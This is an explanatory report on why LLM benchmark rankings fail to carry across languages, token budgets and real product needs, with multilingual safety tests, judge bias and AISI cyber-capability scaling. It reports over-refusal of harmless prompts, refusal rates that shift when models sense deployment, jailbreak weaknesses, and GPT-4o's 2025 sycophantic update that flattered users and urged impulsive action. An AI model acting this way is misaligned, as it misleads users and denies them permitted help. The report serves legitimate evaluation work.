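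A model sometimes answers a question correctly in English but wrongly in the local language. To measure this, Romanou and colleagues took the region-specific questions that each model answered correctly in English and calculated the share it got wrong in the original language. This share ranged from 9.3% to 57.5%. They then subtracted the corresponding share for region-agnostic questions to remove the effect of general difficulty with the language. At most 5.8 percentage points remained for any model, so most of these failures seem to come from weak language skills.

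### Why the order mostly holds but the top choice may be wrong

Romanou and colleagues also ranked the models separately in each language and compared each ranking with the overall one. The rank correlation averaged 0.859 for questions in the original language and 0.888 for the English translations. Yet Gemini, the overall winner in the original languages, came first in only 55 of the 91 languages. GPT-5.5, the overall winner in English, came first on only 28 of the 91 sets of translated questions.

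As Du and colleagues found with prompts, two rankings can be highly correlated and still put different models first. The 23 models' average scores in the original languages ranged from about 35% to 80%, so most pairs were far enough apart to keep their order, but Gemini led GPT-5.5 by only 2.2 points. If the top two models swap places and the other 21 keep theirs, the rank correlation is still 0.999.

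In English, GPT-5.5 led Gemini by 0.1 points, 71.3% to 71.2%. Rankings correlated slightly better in English than in the original languages, but the winner changed much more often because the top two were practically tied. GPT-5.5 also wrote the translations, which could easily have raised its score by 0.1 points.

The figure of 36 languages makes Gemini look weaker than it was, because only 8 of the 36 differences were statistically significant. In Kannada, GPT-5.5 beat Gemini by one question out of 541, or 0.18 points. In Oromo, the small model Gemma 3-4B came first with 27% to Gemini's 23%, but random guessing would score 25%, so neither score is a reason to choose a model. The Maithili result is more worrying, because Gemma 3-12B scored 47% and Gemini 37% on 245 questions. For most of the 36 languages, the data can't show which of the two models is better, so a buyer has no reason to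 switch or to trust the overall winner's lead.

User votes also vary by language. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) analysed votes on Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers, and found models that ranked among the top few for one language but well below that for another.

Rankings are even less stable when the models' scores are already close. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) tested five models with the Political Compass, a 62-statement questionnaire that places respondents on an economic and a social axis. Compared with the English results, four or five of the ten pairwise rankings reversed in Spanish or French. Some, but not all, of those pairs were nearly tied. On the economic axis in Spanish, all four reversals involved Mistral Large, which moved from the least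 left-wing of the five models to the most left-wing.

The broad conclusion was more consistent across languages than the ranking of the models. All five models were left of centre on economics in all three languages, and only GPT-3.5 in French was on the authoritarian side of the social axis. For exam accuracy, by contrast, rankings are usually more stable than scores.

Levy Yeyati and colleagues repeated the test with fresh machine translations, and all 13 of the clearest shifts kept their direction, although one shrank and was no longer clear. The official translations therefore can't be the whole explanation. Wording still mattered for GPT-3.5, whose 2.1-unit shift to the right between English and Spanish vanished when they paraphrased both questionnaires. They also cite a study by Weeber and colleagues that used different questions and found very few differences between five Western European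 languages. The 40 to 50% figure describes one questionnaire and five models, so it shouldn't be read as a typical rate for language models.

### When a translated test can replace a native one

The clinics' cheapest remedy would be to translate their English exam. In October 2026, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, tested how well this works. They ran 29 models on machine translations of MMLU, a broad collection of English exam questions, and on tests originally written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. These are five of their seven comparisons:

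| Native test | Agreement with translated MMLU (Kendall's τ) | Models in both top fives |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish university entrance and professional licensing exams | 0.89 | 5 |
| Estonian school exams | 0.88 | 5 |
| Norwegian broadcaster's quiz | 0.85 | 4 |
| Danish citizenship and residence tests | 0.82 | 3 |
| Facts about Sweden | 0.51 | 3 |

A τ of 0.51 means that about one in four pairs of models changes order. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval for τ of 0.25 to 0.74.

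High agreement was partly guaranteed, because the models ranged from under 2 billion parameters to over 70 billion, and large models tend to beat small ones on any test. Thellmann and colleagues therefore tested whether the translated score still helped predict the native score after accounting for a model's size and its reading comprehension in that language. It clearly did in four of the seven comparisons. The evidence was marginal for the Danish tests and for a small set of Estonian questions, and the translated score did not significantly improve the prediction for the Swedish facts.

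They conclude that a translated test is a reasonable substitute when it covers much the same content as the native one. Local content alone doesn't prevent agreement, as the Norwegian quiz shows. The Swedish facts test was also the only one that required open-ended answers, so its poor agreement may be partly due to the format.

This is moderately good news for the clinics, because the Swedish exams that matched best include licensing exams for doctors and pharmacists, and most medical knowledge is the same everywhere. But all five languages are European, and translation may distort questions more in Thai or Swahili.

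### Safety in ten languages

Government AI institutes from several countries have tested whether safeguards hold outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the joint exercise, led by the Singapore institute. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk the model out of its rules. A judge model graded the answers and human annotators then reviewed them. The human verdict counted where the two disagreed.

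Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Across languages, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%, though the report doesn't identify which is which. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time. On privacy, English did worse than some other languages, trailing the best by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other.

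The results are indicative at best. The published figures come from a single run per language, although repeat runs in English and Japanese were reasonably consistent. Most languages had few annotators. Annotators in Canada judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian circumstances, under which some prompts no longer tested misuse. Both models are several generations old, so the size of the gap may be quite different for current models.

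An average gap also hides differences between models. In Swahili, the two models' results were up to 31 percentage points apart in some harm categories. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports a clearer example, in which the model that refused more often in English refused less often in Kannada. When the prompt suggested real deployment, Qwen3-32B refused 80.9% of harmful requests in English and Gemma-3-27B refused 71.9%. In Kannada, Qwen refused 63.8% and Gemma 93.0%. A buyer who chose Qwen as the more cautious model based on the English results would get a model whose refusal rate in Kannada was 29 percentage points lower than Gemma's.

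A model may have a high refusal rate because it refuses everything it finds confusing, including harmless prompts. *IndicSafe* (2026) found that one Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi. Al Sahili and colleagues found that, outside English, their small Llama model refused too few harmful requests, while their small Qwen model refused too many harmless ones. A medical chat service is not much use if it refuses ordinary questions about medicines, so the clinics would need to test with both harmful and harmless prompts in each language.

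### Judge models across languages

Using a judge model avoids the expense of human annotators who speak ten languages, but in the joint test its ratings differed from the annotators' on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and more than 5% in six of the ten languages. In the most common kind of disagreement, the judge model rated an answer as acceptable when it opened with a warning but then gave harmful information.

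Judges are also inconsistent between languages. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) cites Fu and Liu's test of five judges in 25 languages, in which agreement between languages averaged about 0.3 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was even lower for lower-resource languages.

Judges tend to give higher marks in languages they are weaker in. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave eight judges the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using professional human translations. The prompted judges' average marks differed across languages by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, with Hindi and Hebrew near the top and Italian and French near the bottom. Two newer judges showed the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues suspect that uncertainty makes judges lenient, although it didn't explain the whole effect.

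The usual way of checking a judge misses this bias. An evaluator shows the judge two answers and counts how often it prefers the better one, and in many languages these judges did so over 90% of the time. But with one pass mark for all languages, the share of answers that passed differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. A generous judge raises both models' marks, so the bias has little effect on a comparison of A and B in Swahili. It could badly mislead someone who wants to know whether A's Swahili answers are good enough, or whether A is as safe in Swahili as in English.

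The bias sometimes depends on which judge is paired with which language. Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, had six models grade the same software work in eight languages. On a 100-point scale, GPT-4o's marks averaged 35.6 points higher than GPT-5.4's in English but 11.3 points lower in Spanish. Seven of the 15 pairs of judges swapped order significantly between languages.

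Mahmood and colleagues estimate this interaction without any human labels. For judge b in language ℓ, it is

β̂(ℓ, b) = S̄(ℓ, b) − S̄(b) − S̄(ℓ) + S̄

where S̄(ℓ, b) is the judge's average mark in that language, S̄(b) its average over all languages, S̄(ℓ) the average of all judges in that language, and S̄ the overall average. Subtracting β̂ from the marks raised a panel's agreement with human preferences from 68.7% to 76.6% on a separate dataset. The correction can't remove a bias that all judges share, because that bias is already part of S̄(ℓ). Unfortunately, the leniency that Zhou and colleagues found is largely of this kind.

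How well an LLM judge transfers across languages may depend on what it grades. Chung and Freienthal (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, had six models write customer-support dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian from identical specifications. A judge ranked the models similarly in all three languages for grammar and fluency. When it had to infer the specification from a dialogue, 6 to 9 of the 15 pairs of models changed order between languages. They also report near-zero correlations between languages for coherence rankings, but this seems inconsistent with their own table of average marks, where the six models are in almost the same order in each language.

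*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), however, found that the best and worst open-weight judges were much the same in every language, although judges were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. An evaluator might therefore choose a judge based on English results, but would still have to measure its error rate in Swahili. Researchers don't always do this. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that used judges for several languages or for lower-resource ones, and found that researchers often relied on a single judge and tended to trust it too much.

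### Which products can rely on English results

English results are enough, as far as language goes, for a product that people will use only in English. They are also useful for narrowing a list of candidate models. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, all four commercial models beat every open-weight model on average, both in the original languages and in English. An English test would therefore have ruled out the weakest candidates for most languages, but it would not have been a safe way to choose among the remaining models.

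A translated test may be enough to compare models for a product that depends on widely taught knowledge, such as a homework helper for school science. A product that answers questions about local law, benefits or customs needs test questions from that country, because places that share a language can still differ greatly. On region-specific questions from mainland China, models scored 3.6 points higher on average in Chinese than in English, but on questions from Hong Kong they scored 1.2 points lower.

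Products that must refuse harmful requests, or that filter content with a fixed pass mark, need testing in every language they serve. Any product whose owner wants to claim that it is good enough also needs this testing, because an English score does not reliably predict how many points a model will lose in other languages.

The clinics fall into most of these groups. A's four-point lead is small compared with the differences a change of language can produce, so the Thai and Swahili results should count for more than the English exam. Existing benchmarks won't be enough, because *INCLUDE-2.0* has no Thai questions and only 491 in Swahili, 482 from Kenya and 9 from Tanzania. The network could translate the general medical questions, but local clinicians would need to write the questions on prescription rules and available services and mark at least a sample of the answers.

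## Generalising from one token budget

The clinics' exam allowed long reasoning, but their chat service will have to give short replies. A smaller token budget could lower both models' scores and could also put B ahead.

### What a token budget does

When a model uses up its token budget, the software stops it, even mid-sentence, which evaluators call truncation. Models usually reason before they answer, so a truncated response often contains no answer, and the scorer marks the question wrong.

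Stating a token budget in the prompt can also change how a model reasons. In *Mind the Cap*, Goyal and Ray (2026) kept the real budget at 2,048 tokens and changed only the stated one. The small open model Qwen3-8B solved 63.2% of a set of Thai maths problems with a stated budget of 128 tokens, and 58.1% with a stated budget of 2,048. Three similar comparisons with the same model showed no significant effect, so this is weak evidence that stating a tight budget helps. Still, two evaluators with the same real budget can get different scores if their prompts state different budgets.

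In an agent task, where a model works through many steps with tools, the whole run ends when the token budget runs out. The model rereads the task history at each step, and evaluators usually count the tokens it reads as well as those it writes. An agent can therefore use a million tokens while writing only a small part of them. A 4,096-token budget in a question-answering test typically covers only what the model writes, so the two budgets aren't comparable.

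A model may be able to answer a question given enough tokens but not within the budget. The clinics need to know whether it can answer within the budget, since a patient gets nothing from an answer that the software cut off. A company that leaves an agent working on a database overnight is closer to needing to know what the model can do given enough tokens, as is a safety tester who wants to know if a model could carry out a cyber-attack.

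### How a small budget can change the winner

Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, measured how much the budget matters to a ranking. They gave four open models 2,017 questions from three benchmarks, at seven budgets from 64 to 4,096 tokens, which makes 56,476 runs. These are the results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems:

| Model | 256 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
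|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.3 70B | 62.4% | 77.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 48.6% | 94.9% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 41.7% | 67.0% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 7.7% | 91.7% |

Three of the six pairs of models changed order between the two token budgets. LLaMA-3.3 70B fell from first to third, and Qwen rose from last to second. At each budget, the top model's lead over the second was statistically significant.

The reversals on the two harder benchmarks are less certain. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, LLaMA-3.3 70B led by 15 points at 1,024 tokens. At 4,096, GPT-OSS led by 70.8% to 67.1%, a difference that was not significant. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-OSS finished ahead by 51.0% to 50.0%, a difference of two questions out of 198.

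The smallest model, LLaMA-3 8B, scored highest on GPQA-Diamond at 512 tokens, with 21.2%. Random guessing would score 25% because each question has four options. Scores can fall below that because an unfinished answer counts as wrong, so a ranking at this budget mostly reflects which models finish within the limit.

Truncation affected some models far more than others. Even with 4,096 tokens, Qwen ran out on 59.7% of the GPQA-Diamond questions, while LLaMA-3.3 70B ran out on 0.5%. Guedes de Souza and Panisson therefore also compared the models using only questions that all four had finished. At 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS still beat Qwen on these questions, by 95.9% to 93.2% on GSM8K (1,264 questions) and by 85.9% to 64.8% on GPQA-Diamond (71 questions). On MATH-500, where GPT-OSS had led because it finished more often, Qwen moved into first place with 86.7%.

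This check supports GPT-OSS's lead at the generous budget, but the paper reports no equivalent test for LLaMA's lead at 256 tokens. LLaMA may have led there only because it reached the answer in fewer tokens. In that case, its lead would be weak evidence of mathematical ability, but it would be a real advantage in a product with a 256-token limit.

Some answers also went from right to wrong as the budget grew. This happened on 3.6% to 25.8% of questions, depending on the model and benchmark, or up to 19.1% when only finished answers are counted. Guedes de Souza and Panisson attribute these losses to overthinking, but their set-up makes that doubtful. They ran the models at temperature 0, which should remove randomness, and didn't mention the budget in their prompts. A model that finishes in 400 tokens under a budget of 512 should therefore write the same text under a budget of 4,096.

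Ordinary variation between runs seems a more likely cause. When Goyal and Ray repeated a request on their own system, they got identical text in only 23 of 50 cases. LLaMA-3 8B, which had the most losses, was also the only model that Guedes de Souza and Panisson ran through three hosting companies.

All four models are small and fairly old, and the study left out dedicated reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 because a limit on visible output may not limit their hidden reasoning. Buyers of the strongest models usually choose a reasoning-effort setting instead of a token limit. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tests whether models can identify which meaning of a word a sentence uses. It compared the top three models at the highest setting they all share, where GPT-5.5 scored 95.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 94.9% and Claude Opus 4.8 94.2%. They ranked in the same order when each used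 its own best setting.

Extra reasoning effort doesn't help every model equally, though. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) tested models as graders of proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the reference grades 84% of the time at its default setting, and did no better at a higher setting that used about four times as many reasoning tokens and cost four times as much. GPT-OSS-120B rose from 72% agreement at minimal effort to 84% at its highest setting, so a buyer who compared the two models at minimal effort would underrate it.

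### Frontier models on long tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has studied much larger budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, and adds earlier AISI results from two cybersecurity benchmarks. Together, the results cover 12 models, though no benchmark was run on all of them.

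They plotted success against the number of tokens used. If κᵢ is the token count at which run i first produces a correct answer, the success rate at budget t is

S(t) = (number of runs with κᵢ ≤ t) / (number of runs).

An evaluation with one budget gives a single point on this curve. If the curve is still rising at that point, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do. The table shows how much the average score rose between the budget that evaluators typically use (the top of the range, where practice varies) and the largest budget tested:

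| Benchmark | Typical budget | Largest budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

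The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. Token budgets still matter in software, even though the gains there were small. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports a gain of about 25% on the same two software benchmarks because it starts from 1 million tokens instead of 7.3 or 16 million. Most of the improvement happens before a run reaches the typical budget.

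Newer models generally scored higher at the largest budgets because they solved harder tasks, and did so more consistently. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores levelled off early as the budget grew, while later models mostly kept improving. Testing with a small token budget therefore understates the difference between an old model and its replacement, which matters to an organisation deciding whether to upgrade. Buyers often can't check for this, since 42 of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed gave no token limit.

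AISI's cybersecurity tests show that a low token limit can miss tasks a model is able to solve. Models solved around 8% of the tasks only after the budget passed 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. One test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with less than 30 million tokens.

The number of tokens needed to complete a task grows with the time a skilled person would take to do it. AISI found this pattern in 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. As a rule of thumb, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task takes millions and a week-long task takes billions.

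That rule is only rough. AISI also describes the relationship as a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. At an exponent of 1.0, tokens grow in proportion to human time, so an hour-long task needs 60 times as many as a one-minute task. The rule of thumb implies about a thousand times as many. Under either version, a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. With 80% reliability, one recent model could complete cyber tasks of about 40 minutes on 2.5 million tokens and tasks of about 4 hours on 50 million.

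### Safety tests and cheap products

A safety test usually has to support an absolute claim, for example that a model can't carry out a certain kind of attack. The attacker will choose the token budget, so a model's failure at the evaluator's budget rules out only attacks that use no more tokens than the evaluator did. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. Such a model could be below a danger threshold at the smaller budget and above it at the larger one.

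In these tests, success rose by roughly the same number of points each time the budget doubled. The model in AISI's example gained 25 points between 2 million and 50 million tokens, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If that continued, another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens. Raising the limit becomes expensive for the evaluator, but an attacker could easily afford 50 million tokens. AISI's runs at that limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

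Comparing models can take much less compute. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (2026), Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues could distinguish successive generations of models using just 20 runs that each stopped at 1 million tokens. The full evaluation took five runs on each of 107 tasks, at 50 million tokens per run. But they found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve, so short runs may show that a model is more capable than the last one without showing whether it has become dangerous.

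Conversely, a test with a generous token budget makes a product with a small one look better than it will be. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per run and gave credit if any was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, submissions after the first added 25.2 points when the software gave the model feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points without that feedback. A programmer with automatic tests can give a model this feedback, but a patient asking about a rash can't tell it which answers are correct.

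Further attempts can also make the final answer worse. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it, so scoring only the last submission lowered the results considerably. All six models levelled off there within the usual 16,000 tokens, which suggests that the clinics wouldn't gain much from a huge budget, but this finding doesn't cover budgets of a few hundred tokens. The small model that graded the answers may also have missed some improvements.

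A large token budget can be realistic for a commercial product. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that costs can rise because models take on longer tasks, or because they spend more relative to what a person would charge for the same task. Spending $60 on a run may be a bargain if it replaces 20 hours of an expert's work, but it would be far too much for a question about cough syrup.

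### Thai and English under the same budget

A token budget allows less content in some languages than in others. Models split text into tokens using a fixed vocabulary, and most vocabularies divide English into fewer pieces than other languages. Goyal and Ray counted the tokens in 1,012 sentences available in many languages. With Qwen3-8B's vocabulary, the Thai version took 2.55 times as many tokens as the English, the Swahili 1.94 times and the German 1.56 times. They call this ratio the token premium.

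They then tested whether the premium distorts comparisons between languages. The model solved 250 school maths problems either by reasoning in Thai or by translating each problem into English first. It attempted each problem eight times with each method. The accuracies below follow from the figures they report:

| Token budget | Translate first | Reason in Thai | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
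| 128 | 0.9% | 0.2% | under 1 |
| 256 | 47.8% | 6.2% | 41.6 |
| 512 | 86.8% | 38.4% | 48.4 |
| 1,024 | 87.9% | 47.1% | 40.8 |
| 4,096 | 87.9% | 47.3% | 40.6 |

At 128 tokens, almost no attempt reaches an answer by either method, so there is hardly any gap. At 512 tokens, nearly all the translated problems are finished, but about 19% of the Thai solutions still exceed the limit, and the gap widens to 48 points. From 1,024 tokens on, raising the limit makes almost no difference, and the gap stays at about 41 points.

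An obvious correction is to give Thai 2.55 times the English budget. If acc(B) is the accuracy of reasoning in Thai with B tokens and r is the premium, the correction adds

Δ(B) = acc(rB) − acc(B).

At 256 tokens, this raises the Thai budget to 652 and adds 38.9 points, which shrinks the gap from 41.6 points to 2.7. At 1,024 tokens it adds only 0.15 points, because the Thai solutions that will succeed already do so within that budget.

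An evaluator who applied the correction only at 256 tokens would conclude that the model reasons about as well in Thai as by translating. That would be wrong, because many of the translated solutions are also unfinished at this budget, and the correction does not account for them. To see the stable gap, the evaluator has to raise the budget until neither method improves.

In Swahili, the better method depends on the token budget. With 128 tokens, reasoning in Swahili scored 8.7% and translating first scored 0.6%, because translation used up tokens before the model started on the problem. With 4,096 tokens, translating first led by 23.3 points. Both scores at 128 tokens are too low for the difference to matter much in practice, but they show that a test with a tight budget can favour the method that does worse with a larger one.

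Goyal and Ray checked their main results with 540,000 new runs, each with its own enforced limit, and the effect for Thai was 38.6 points, compared with 38.9 originally. The findings are narrow because they come from only two 8-billion-parameter models and one maths benchmark. The remaining 41 points can't be attributed to weak reasoning in Thai alone, because the two methods differ in several ways. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, the best commercial models did better in the original language than in English translation, so the gap may not exist for them.

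The token premium depends on the model's vocabulary as well as the language. For Thai it was 2.55 with Qwen3-8B and 2.19 with Llama-3.1-8B. If the clinics limited replies to 300 tokens, a Thai patient would get about as much content as in 118 English tokens with Qwen3-8B and 137 with Llama-3.1-8B. The same limit would therefore be stricter with Qwen3-8B.

### Budgets in dollars

Token limits can also be unfair when models' prices differ widely. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the same amount of money for each of 160 bookkeeping tasks. It converted dollars to tokens at each vendor's list price, assuming nine input tokens for every output token. Claude-Fable-5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so a million tokens cost 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 50 = $14, and one dollar bought about 71,000. Muse-Spark-1.1 cost about a ninth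 as much per token.

| Model | Tokens for $1 | Score at $1 | Score at $50 | Average spend at $50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Fable-5 | 71,420 | 11.8% | 55.2% | $32.36 |
| Muse-Spark-1.1 | 645,160 | 47.2% | about 52% | $5.25 |

Each score is the share of grading criteria that a model met. With a $1 budget, Claude-Fable-5 scored zero on 38.8% of the tasks. It gained 30 points when the budget rose to $5, but was still about three points behind at $10 and took the lead only at $50. A firm that chose it because of the $50 result would pay about $27 more per task for three extra points. That could be worthwhile if a bookkeeping error costs thousands, but would be a poor deal for routine data entry.

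The other three models gained between 2.8 and 12.3 points over the same range, so price mattered much more for some models than others. The comparison will also go out of date when a vendor changes its prices, even if the models stay the same.

Ranking models by time can give yet another order. In the benchmark's main test, with a limit of 5 million tokens, Muse-Spark-1.1 took 81 minutes per run on average and Claude-Fable-5 took 22. Muse-Spark-1.1, the cheaper model, would suit overnight work better than a request that someone is waiting on. *DecompGym* (2026), which tests agents on designing algorithms, also found that models rank differently by tokens than by time.

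A company can't work out the effect of a token budget from its usage logs alone. Benchek and colleagues found that raising the budget improved scores overall, but that under any given budget, models tended to score lower on the tasks where they used more tokens. Hard tasks take more tokens and still go wrong more often. A manager who saw that the longest runs had the worst results might cut the budget and make the results worse.

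### Testing at the budget the product will use

A product with a fixed token limit needs a test at that limit, with unfinished answers counted as failures. If the limit isn't settled, the evaluator can often get the scores for many budgets from one set of long runs. This works when the software stops the model without telling it about the budget, because a reply cut off at 300 tokens is then the same as the first 300 tokens of a longer one. The evaluator records where each correct answer appears, and the accuracy at any smaller budget is the share of answers that were correct and complete within that budget. Goyal and Ray used this method to predict their three main effects for Qwen3-8B, and the predictions differed from the results of separate runs by 0.65 points on average.

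The clinics could use it to check whether A's lead on the exam holds at 300 or 500 tokens. But each exam answer is a single letter, whereas advice to a patient that stops early could leave out the sentence telling them to go to hospital, so a clinician would have to read the shortened replies. The network will probably also instruct the model to be brief, so that patients don't receive half a reply. That instruction changes what the model writes from the first word, and the clinics can't tell from the old long runs how A and B would respond to it.

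## When the test measures a different quality from the one the product needs

Suppose the clinics rerun their exam in Thai and Swahili, with several prompts and the chat service's own token limit, and A still leads. They would know that A is better at picking the right answer to a medical question, but not whether it gives patients better advice.

### How a test and a need come apart

Evaluators often can't score the needed quality directly, so they score something easier to count. Mondal and Bhardwaj examined 28 deployments, including a healthcare algorithm that used patients' cost to the insurer as a proxy for how much care they needed. But a sick person who rarely sees a doctor costs an insurer very little. The programme that used the algorithm enrolled too few Black patients, and predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed that.

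A test may also cover only part of the needed quality. Programming benchmarks usually run a model's code to check that its outputs are correct, which reveals little about security. Mondal and Bhardwaj cite a study in which nearly 40% of the solutions from code-writing systems contained security vulnerabilities, even though such systems scored well on the usual benchmarks. They selected documented failures, so their cases show that this happens but not how often.

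The most troublesome tests reward behaviour that makes the product worse. On a five-option exam with no penalty for wrong answers, a blind guess earns a fifth of a mark on average and a blank earns nothing, so a model should always guess. A patient is often better off hearing "I don't know". If a wrong answer does k times as much harm as a right one does good, a model that is right with probability p should answer only when

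p − k(1 − p) > 0, or p > k/(1 + k).

With k = 3, the model should answer only if it is at least 75% sure. A developer who trains a model to do well on the exam would train it to ignore that threshold.

### What 29 experts found in 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how well the designers of language-model benchmarks deal with these problems. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a small language model screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts then read the papers in their own fields and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

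For each benchmark, the reviewers recorded how its designers defined the quality they wanted to measure, which task they chose to represent it, how they scored the answers and what they claimed about the results.

| Stage | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| Definition | 21.8% gave no definition of the quality; of the definitions given, 47.8% were contested |
| Task | Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks; 12.3% took all their items from whatever data was readily available, and another 27.0% took some that way |
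| Scoring | 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matches with a reference answer; only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results |
| Claims | 46.6% gave no evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure |

Together, the figures in the first row mean that only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Some of the other figures are less worrying than they look, because exact matching suits a sum with one right answer, and a benchmark can be valid even if its designers never argued that it was.

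One expert read most of the review's papers alone, and on the 46 papers that two experts read, their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, including some that buyers see most often. Still, missing definitions and statistical tests are fairly easy to spot, so the shares it reports are unlikely to be far off.

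Bean and colleagues recommend that test designers define the quality they want to measure, measure only that quality, choose representative items and acknowledge the limits of reused data. They also recommend preparing for test questions leaking into training data, comparing models statistically, analysing the errors and justifying the claim that the test is valid.

Measuring only the intended quality is hard because every task also draws on other abilities. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a structured format that software can read, such as JSON. A model can get the format wrong even when its answer is correct, so Bean and colleagues suggest testing formatting separately and allowing retries. The choice of questions also matters. A benchmark that reuses questions from a no-calculator maths contest will contain numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so it won't predict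 how well a model handles less convenient numbers.

Error analysis is the easiest recommendation for a buyer to adopt. The buyer reads the wrong answers and checks whether they show a lack of the quality the product needs. If A lost most of its marks on the exam by misreading tables of blood results, and patients will never send such tables, the score understates A's fitness for the chat service. If A lost them by missing signs of an emergency, the 88% score greatly overstates its fitness.

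Bean and colleagues demonstrate their review's checklist on GSM8K, the school maths benchmark from the token-budget tests. GSM8K does well on several points, including its original questions and clear description of the task. They consider it generally valid for school maths, but less valid as a measure of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic.

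### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company that runs many evaluations can still miss the quality that matters. This happened to OpenAI in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made it noticeably more sycophantic, so that it agreed with users and tried to please them too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, as well as flattering them.

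OpenAI had trained the update partly by reinforcement learning. In this method, the model writes responses, and training makes those that score highly on a set of reward signals more likely. One new signal came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

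The updated model then went through four kinds of checks:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | How the model felt to talk to | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the launch |
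| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of users who got the new version | Users seemed to like it |

None of the deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The expert testers weren't specifically told to look for it either, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

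OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because a few testers had a bad feeling about it. It chose to launch, mainly because users had liked the model. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the model's behavior was clearly a problem. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

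More tests of the same kind would not have helped. A larger A/B test would have measured more precisely how much users liked the new model, but their approval was part of the problem. Training also relied on users' reactions, so the test had the same weakness. The safety evaluations mostly covered users who wanted to cause harm, but a sycophantic model can harm someone who only wants advice.

Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and committed to treating problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. Proxy measurements or testers' impressions can now be enough to block one, even when the A/B results look good. OpenAI also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, describe known limitations when it announces an update, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

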